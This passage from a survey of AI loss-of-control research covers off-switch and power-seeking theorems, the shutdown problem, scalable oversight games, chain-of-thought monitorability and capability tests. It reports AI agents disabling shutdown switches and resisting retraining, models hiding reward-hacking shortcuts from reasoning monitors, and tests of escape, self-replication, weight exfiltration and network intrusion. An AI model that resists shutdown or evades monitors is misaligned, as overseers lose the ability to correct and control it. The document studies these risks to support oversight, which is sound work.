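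| Chance the action is good (*p*) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | about 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | about 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | about 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | about 0.02 |

At *p* = 0.6, acting alone would lose value on average, so a robot that didn't defer would switch itself off. At *p* = 0.95, it would act without permission. A human who is wrong one time in five is worth consulting in the first case but not in the second. So a machine that knows more has less reason to defer to a fallible human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

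In this model, a robot that ignores the human benefits the human, provided its probabilities are right. The danger arises when the robot is overconfident. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.95 when the true value is 0.6, and the human errs 20 percent of the time. The robot calculates an expected payoff of 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from deferring, so it acts. Acting actually loses 2 on average, while deferring would have gained 3.2.

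Designers could make the robot more doubtful, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

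The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human, which is the main reason it cannot be used to rebut the argument from unintended goals. A robot that treated the off switch as a random event would never strictly prefer to wait for the human's decision.

Later versions of the game refine the result. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the machine decides whether to defer by comparing its confidence in itself with its confidence in the human. It may reason faster than the human but know less about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine that is certain of the human's preferences will disable its switch when the human is imperfectly rational. Uncertainty is necessary for the machine to defer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

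*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, giving either of them more information can make the machine defer more or less. Learning more reliably makes the machine defer less only in the simple version of the game, where its extra knowledge concerns the question it would ask the human.

### The power-seeking theorem

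The off-switch game models a machine whose goal is to help. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens across all the goals a machine could have.

In a simple example, an agent must end up permanently in one of four outcomes, one of which is shutdown. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best policy therefore has a three in four chance of avoiding shutdown. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the chance rises to 99 in 100, because staying on leaves more outcomes available.

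The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They use "most" in this sense when they state that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

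In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends on one final screen if a ghost catches the player, while survival leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with no choice left has a power of 1/2, and one that can settle permanently in either of two states has 2/3. Power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others.

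The theorem is also limited to optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward, in a finite world that the agent can see completely. The result about shutdown further assumes that the agent maximises only its long-run average reward. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and developers don't choose rewards at random. The paper acknowledges most of these limits and cautions that it does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

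Turner later became more critical of the work, and came to agree with a critic who had called it misguided to think about optimal policies. Turner still thinks the theorems reveal something about systems that plan using internal goals. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many other ways of making decisions, including settling for an option that is good enough. The results therefore do not depend on perfect optimisation, but the extension still counts possible goals without establishing which ones training produces. In the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner also rejects as "~0 evidence" a related counting argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because so many possible goals would lead them to.

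The philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption of random goals but draws a much weaker conclusion from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single decision between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Over a series of decisions, it tends to favour actions that allow more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues found, but those actions can put its survival at risk. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Roulette can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

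Gallow finds that such an agent would often protect its desires from change. It might therefore resist being shut down for retraining, which is a common reason to stop a faulty system. He concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the states it can reach. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which gives designers an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all these states as much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

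This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. In the example with four outcomes, describing shutdown as three states, say with the machine's light red, green or off, lowers the chance of avoiding it from three in four to one in two, even though the danger is the same. The theorem still shows that avoiding shutdown doesn't require a survival instinct, which is the point Omohundro and LeCun disagreed about.

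Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theorem to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that training fixes an agent's goals in familiar situations, and that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. Under these assumptions, most of the possible goals would favour avoiding shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that systems learn general ideas rather than isolated cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. He is right that equal likelihood is implausible, but the agent that went to a coin's old position shows that training can leave a goal partly undetermined in ways its designers miss. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with shutdown.

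### The shutdown problem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley described the shutdown problem as the task of building an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A switched-off computer meets the first two but fails the third because it does no work.

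Thornley proved that a large class of agents fails. Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. His theorem assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
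- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it likes more.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to get it pressed if it expects to do better by being shut down. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 7 on average. If it cuts the chance of a press to 10 percent, it gets 9.4. If shutdown were worth 12 instead, the agent would do better by pressing the button itself.

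Designers might try to make the agent indifferent between shutdown and carrying on. But if it were indifferent between shutdown and earning 5 coins, and between shutdown and earning 10, then by transitivity it would be indifferent between 5 coins and 10, so it would have no reason to work well.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent asked to shut down learns that people expect something bad to happen if it carries on, and if it cares about human preferences, it also has a reason to comply with the request itself. Anyone using the theorem to predict a catastrophe would have to show that the agent would ignore both considerations even after an urgent warning.

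The objection fairly describes what the theorem leaves out, but it relies on the agent caring at least somewhat about what people want. Designers looking for a proof of safety can't assume this. Thornley's result is more useful as a warning to designers than as a prediction. An agent with ordinary, consistent preferences won't reliably leave its shutdown button alone unless something else in its goals makes it do so.

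### Attempts to avoid the impossibility results

Impossibility proofs also show which assumptions a designer could drop. Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. His agents have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent prefers 10 coins to 5 if both take an hour, but has no preference between operating for an hour and operating for a day, so it has no reason to give anything up for more time.

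In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, reported training small agents to behave this way in simple grid worlds. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and chose almost at random between longer and shorter games. Thorstad points out that choosing this way loses coins. If a short game offers one coin and a long game 100, an agent that picks each length equally often averages about 50, while an ordinary agent takes the 100. Cullen and colleagues know about this problem. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely dangerous resistance is, which the theorem doesn't establish.

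*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard criteria for corrigibility, the acceptance of correction and shutdown, in every environment of a certain broad class. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority. If rewards were instead added into a single total and obedience were worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 would justify disobedience. If obedience ranks first and the task reward only decides between equally obedient actions, no task reward can justify disobedience.

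*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as a game in which the human tells the machine to shut down, and argues that the machine needs both uncertainty about human preferences and some outcomes it cannot compare. Non-Archimedean utilities are values that no amount of something less important can outweigh, so they resemble the strict ranking of rewards.

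*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes giving the system the goal of being shut down. The shutdown button sits between an inner barrier and a stronger outer one. Once the system can break through the inner barrier, it does so and presses the button, which warns people before the system is capable enough to do harm outside. The paper offers only an informal theorem and acknowledges that it assumes a great deal. It assumes that designers anticipate every dangerous ability, that the system pursues the right goal correctly, that its abilities don't jump past the warning stage, and that people stop development after the warning.

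### Applying the theorems to real systems

Today's language models don't come with a list of preferences or a reward function that an inspector could check against a theorem. Developers use rewards in training, but the finished model may have learned something else. It is therefore easier to prove that an agent with strictly ranked rewards accepts shutdown than to establish that a particular trained model is such an agent, which nobody has yet done for a frontier model.

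Proof is more practical for the software around a model than for the model itself. Engineers can precisely define what it means for a sandbox to block all network traffic, or for a permission system never to release a password, and they can prove that some programs meet these definitions. Such a proof holds however clever the model is. It doesn't cover hardware flaws or routes the specification omits, and it won't stop an employee whom the model persuades to give it access. A law requiring proof of safety for a whole AI system would currently exclude every general-purpose model, but a law requiring proof only for selected safeguards could be workable.

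Testers can also use the theorems to decide what to measure. In the off-switch game, the result depends on how often human reviewers are wrong and on whether the machine's confidence matches its accuracy. Testers can measure both on real tasks, although a laboratory task may be easier to judge than the decisions people eventually hand over to AI. They can also run shutdown tests on actual models to check whether a clear request changes what a system does, which is the point Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

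## Experiments with a weaker overseer

In the off-switch game, the value of leaving a human in charge depends on how often that human misjudges the machine. Researchers can measure something close to this by having a weaker person or model judge a stronger model. They choose questions they know the answers to, hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge is right. Then they repeat the test with a weaker judge or a stronger model. The method belongs to a field called scalable oversight. It works only when the experimenters can check the answers, so it only approximates the case that worries people, where nobody knows the correct answers.

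### Weak teachers and debating models

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label a set of questions, mistakes included, and trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 had copied the weaker model exactly, it would have done no better, but it did. The researchers measured how much of the gap it closed between the weaker model's score and the score GPT-4 would get after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 90 percent, a score of 75 percent would close half the gap. On language tasks, ordinary training on the weaker model's labels closed about a quarter of the gap, and a method that encouraged GPT-4 to stick with its own confident answers closed nearly 80 percent. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is closer to how companies train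 chatbots, ordinary training closed only about a tenth.

Other researchers found the same effect in vision models the following year. But GPT-4's human-written training text probably covered these tasks, so the labels only had to bring out an ability it already had. Burns and colleagues warned that a superhuman system's abilities may be harder to bring out, and that the system may be better at imitating its overseers' mistakes. GPT-4 also had no incentive to mislead its overseer.

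Debate is meant to help even when a model misleads. Two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, on the theory that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. Judges that were themselves language models were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without one. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

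Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran debates on a wider set of tasks the same year. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an assigned answer. They also did better with a debate than by themselves when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, but the results were mixed on problems such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information.

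That difference limits what the 88 percent result shows. Khan's judges hadn't seen the story, but they would have understood it. A person overseeing a far more capable system might have all the information and still be unable to follow it. The result does give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

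The early experiments used few models, so they couldn't show how quickly oversight weakens as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this, following the example of safety regulation in other industries. In the United States, a nuclear reactor's core must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage per year, and nobody could state a comparable figure for the oversight of AI.

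They treat oversight as a contest between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. Models play both roles against one another, and each model gets a separate rating for each role from its wins and losses. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters. If the Guard's rating is lower than Houdini's by some gap, its chance of winning is

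1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With no gap, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/2. At 200 points it is about 24 percent. At 400 points the power of ten is 10, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9 percent, and at 800 points it is 1/101, or about 1 percent. The number 400 is a convention inherited from chess.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. If the Guard is 400 points behind in general ability, its chance of winning is not necessarily 9 percent, because that depends on how much general ability improves skill at the game. If the two roles are equally hard and each point of general ability adds half a point of skill in either role, the gap in skill is 200 points and the Guard wins 24 percent of the time. If each point adds two points of skill, the Guard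 wins 1 percent of the time. The rules can also favour one side. If each point of ability adds one point of skill but the rules give the Guard a 400-point head start, the weaker Guard wins half the time.

Extra general ability doesn't always make a player better at a game. A slightly cleverer toddler is no better at chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Engels and colleagues therefore expected skill at a game to stay flat at first, rise with general ability, and then level off. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, in which models wrote programs that played one another to reach 21. If skill at escaping human control had a similar ceiling, a system could become much more intelligent without becoming harder to contain. Nobody knows whether it does, and the paper's estimates for its main games assume that neither side reaches a ceiling.

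There were four main games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for three rounds and a third picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard reviews the code. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the events and decides who won.

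| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improves, the debaters hardly do | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard improves, Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

The judge's 51.7 percent success rate in Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. Success rates in the other games are far lower, but a player acting at random almost never wins those games. Encouragingly, on three of the four sets of Debate questions, more capable debaters were no better at fooling a given judge, while more capable judges were harder to fool. On the fourth set, ability made little difference to either side.

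The low rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames have different causes. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more hidden faults that worked because they were better programmers, but a Guard was no more likely to miss a working fault from a stronger model than one from a weaker model. In Wargames, Houdini's general ability made little difference, so the rate is low mostly because the game is hard for a weak Guard to win.

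Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight that give the overseer an initial advantage and in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system it watches. Limits on access could provide some of that initial advantage.

### Chains of overseers

The percentages in the table already include some help for the overseer, because they come from nested oversight. In this method, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one. Several AI companies hope to supervise superhuman systems this way. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

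If the gap in general ability is 400 points, each point adds one point of skill in both roles, and the Guard has a 400-point head start, a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps raises the chance to about 58 percent, because each step succeeds about 76 percent of the time and both must succeed (0.76 × 0.76). Without a head start, the same split lowers the chance from 9 percent to less than 6 percent, since each step succeeds only 24 percent of the time. In the most favourable cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, nesting raised the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, but it doesn't help when the task favours the supervised system at every level.

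The risk also accumulates if developers run such a chain for each new generation of models and any failure is permanent. If each round has a 10 percent chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls below one half after seven rounds. At 1 percent, it takes 69 rounds. A regulator that made new generations less frequent would therefore reduce the risk per year, even if oversight did not improve.

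### How closely the games resemble supervision

The 400-point figures are extrapolations. The 14 models in the study scored between 1103 and 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The experiments ran between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which today's agents far surpass. The slopes may have changed since then.

The gradual decline is also partly a product of the method. The Elo formula gives a smooth curve for any game, and the method uses straight lines to relate general ability to skill. Oversight weakened gradually among the models tested, at different speeds in different games, but this can't rule out a sudden drop at a capability none of those models had. Nobody can derive a danger point for regulation from these results, both for that reason and because a capability gap that leaves overseers effective at one task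 may leave them nearly helpless at another.

The games also differ from real supervision in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The models were told to misbehave, and a system that had developed such a tendency in training might act differently. The hidden faults had to get past only automated tests and a model's review, and people would often have found them obvious. Wargames tests storytelling about an escape, which is much easier than escaping. The stories also reflect the narrator's habits, since in 12 percent of the transcripts the scientist whom the AI tried to manipulate was a Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a stock character from a chat site. A real company could add network restrictions, human investigators and an off switch, but it would have to watch for many kinds of misbehaviour at once, without knowing which kind to expect.

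### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This could narrow the gap, because a weaker reader can often follow a plan that it could not have devised. Another AI model usually does the reading, since agents produce far too much text for people to read. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses "monitorability" for how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written reasoning as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile source of such evidence.

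Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning is imperfect because the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this by asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate question, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. At least one of those arguments had to be a justification for an answer the model was inclined to give anyway. The rate of such contradictions reached 13 percent in one production model but was only 0.37 percent in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7, both of which reason at length before answering. These low rates are reassuring about ordinary questions, but they don't show how often a model would leave out something it had been trained not to mention.

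Google has since published evidence on that point in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which uses a small training run, separate from any released model, to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. The analysis concerns shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

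Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving while it was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less often. But this was one small run, and the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

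A developer can avoid such pressure, but ordinary progress may also make reasoning less useful to overseers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of this. The first is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning for overseers to read, and the second is how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like when asked to. Better basic text prediction and some design changes improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

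The link with text prediction is awkward for developers, since the first stage of training is mainly meant to improve text prediction. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the two rise together and asks every frontier company to publish the relationship for its own models. Without such measurements, a change can go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. A high score warns that an overseer may be less able to trust the text, but it isn't evidence of deceit, because a model can have this ability without using it to hide something.

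The UK institute sees the same trend in the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned of this in May 2026. This is stronger evidence than the games provide, because it concerns frontier models and the kind of monitoring that companies use. But it measures the conditions for good monitoring more than the harm that monitoring misses.

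Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less readable for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models with no such damage, the extra training made it easier to predict unsafe responses from the reasoning. If a single stage of training can weaken or restore the readability of a model's reasoning, overseers have to test readability again after each stage.

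## Tests of current models

Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. Experts disagree about which combination of abilities a system would need and how advanced each would have to be. The list defines each ability by a system's observable outputs and the effects of those outputs, so a tester can look for deception, for example, without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

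| Ability | What it means | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans with tools, despite obstacles | Give an agent tasks with checkable results and count its successes |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Compare what a model reports with the record of what it did |
| Theory of mind | Inferring people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Ask where a person will look for an object that someone moved while they were away |
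| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances | Ask whether a transcript comes from a test or from ordinary use |
| Oversight evasion | Getting around monitoring or disabling it | Put a simulated monitor in the way of an assigned goal and see whether the model leaves it alone |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Survey people before and after they talk with the model |
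| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making and maintaining copies or variants of itself | Have an agent attempt the separate steps in a closed environment |

Researchers who test a model's ability usually tell it to do its best. A high score shows what the model can do on request, but not whether it would do the same thing unasked. To test behaviour, researchers give the model a job and a reason or an opportunity to undermine human control, then record what it does.

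### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. One task, described in a review on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

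METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would complete a 12-hour task half the time, a 3-hour task 80 percent of the time and a 48-hour task 20 percent of the time.

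The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one 12-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

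In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. By early 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought this much too conservative. She does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

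The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it replaced the chart with one from a new study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

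The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Growth in the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a bigger achievement than growth from 3 minutes to 30.

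Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, but more recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. The difference matters to anyone who has to respond to a test result, because growth over 21 months would be eightfold at the slower rate and about 38-fold at the faster one.

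METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work because they come with full instructions and a program that can score the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and an escape from human control would be very messy, since people would be trying to prevent it. How worrying a 50 percent success rate is also depends on whether anyone notices the failures. An agent that can retry unseen has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, while one that has to complete five such steps in a row, with any failure raising an alarm, has a 3 percent chance.

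### Self-replication

An AI system that can copy itself to other machines could keep running after its operators switch off the original. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) splits this ability into obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the developer's control, installing copies, and keeping them running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of solving a task within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 when given the hardest versions.

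In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models in 2025. AISI still thought a real attempt at self-replication was unlikely to succeed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require of new customers. They also described a laboratory study in which researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers.

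Cloud companies could make replication harder or easier, without any change to the model, by tightening or dropping their identity checks. An agent might avoid the checks if a person willingly gave it an account, or if it could break into someone else's computers.

Getting money may be less of an obstacle for AI agents than it was. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. More than 100 people from companies, universities and government institutes contributed to the document, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May.

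### Breaking into computer networks

Hacking ability matters for control because a model can use it to gain access that nobody granted. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

Eight months later, two OpenAI models defeated a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network, which AISI spent five months building for a simulated company. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and they received no help.

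| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out much longer.

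Twelve successes in twelve runs don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports several ways in which, according to AISI, the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software but had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services.

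The lack of defenders in these tests matters most for judging loss of control. A run of 15 or 40 hours gives an alert security team time to notice an intruder and cut off its access. But many organisations have no such team, and an escaping system could choose to target them.

Irregular, another evaluator, saw a jump at the same point. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent and 39 percent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, a level it defines partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

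### AI research

The ability to do AI research affects how quickly all other AI abilities improve. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks where a computer can verify success. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

METR later studied Anthropic from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. At the low end of that range, progress that used to take a year takes about nine months.

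METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of acceleration is still more informative than a benchmark because it covers work inside a company, where bottlenecks such as slow experiments would show up.

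Models do much worse when research calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, the staff who scored the designs considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support LeCun and others who expect the hard parts of research to slow self-improvement, but developers may not need good ideas from a model if it can run many more experiments to test their own.

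### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on whole freelance projects instead of selected skills. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed for money, including architecture, animation, video games and data analysis. An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional did. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

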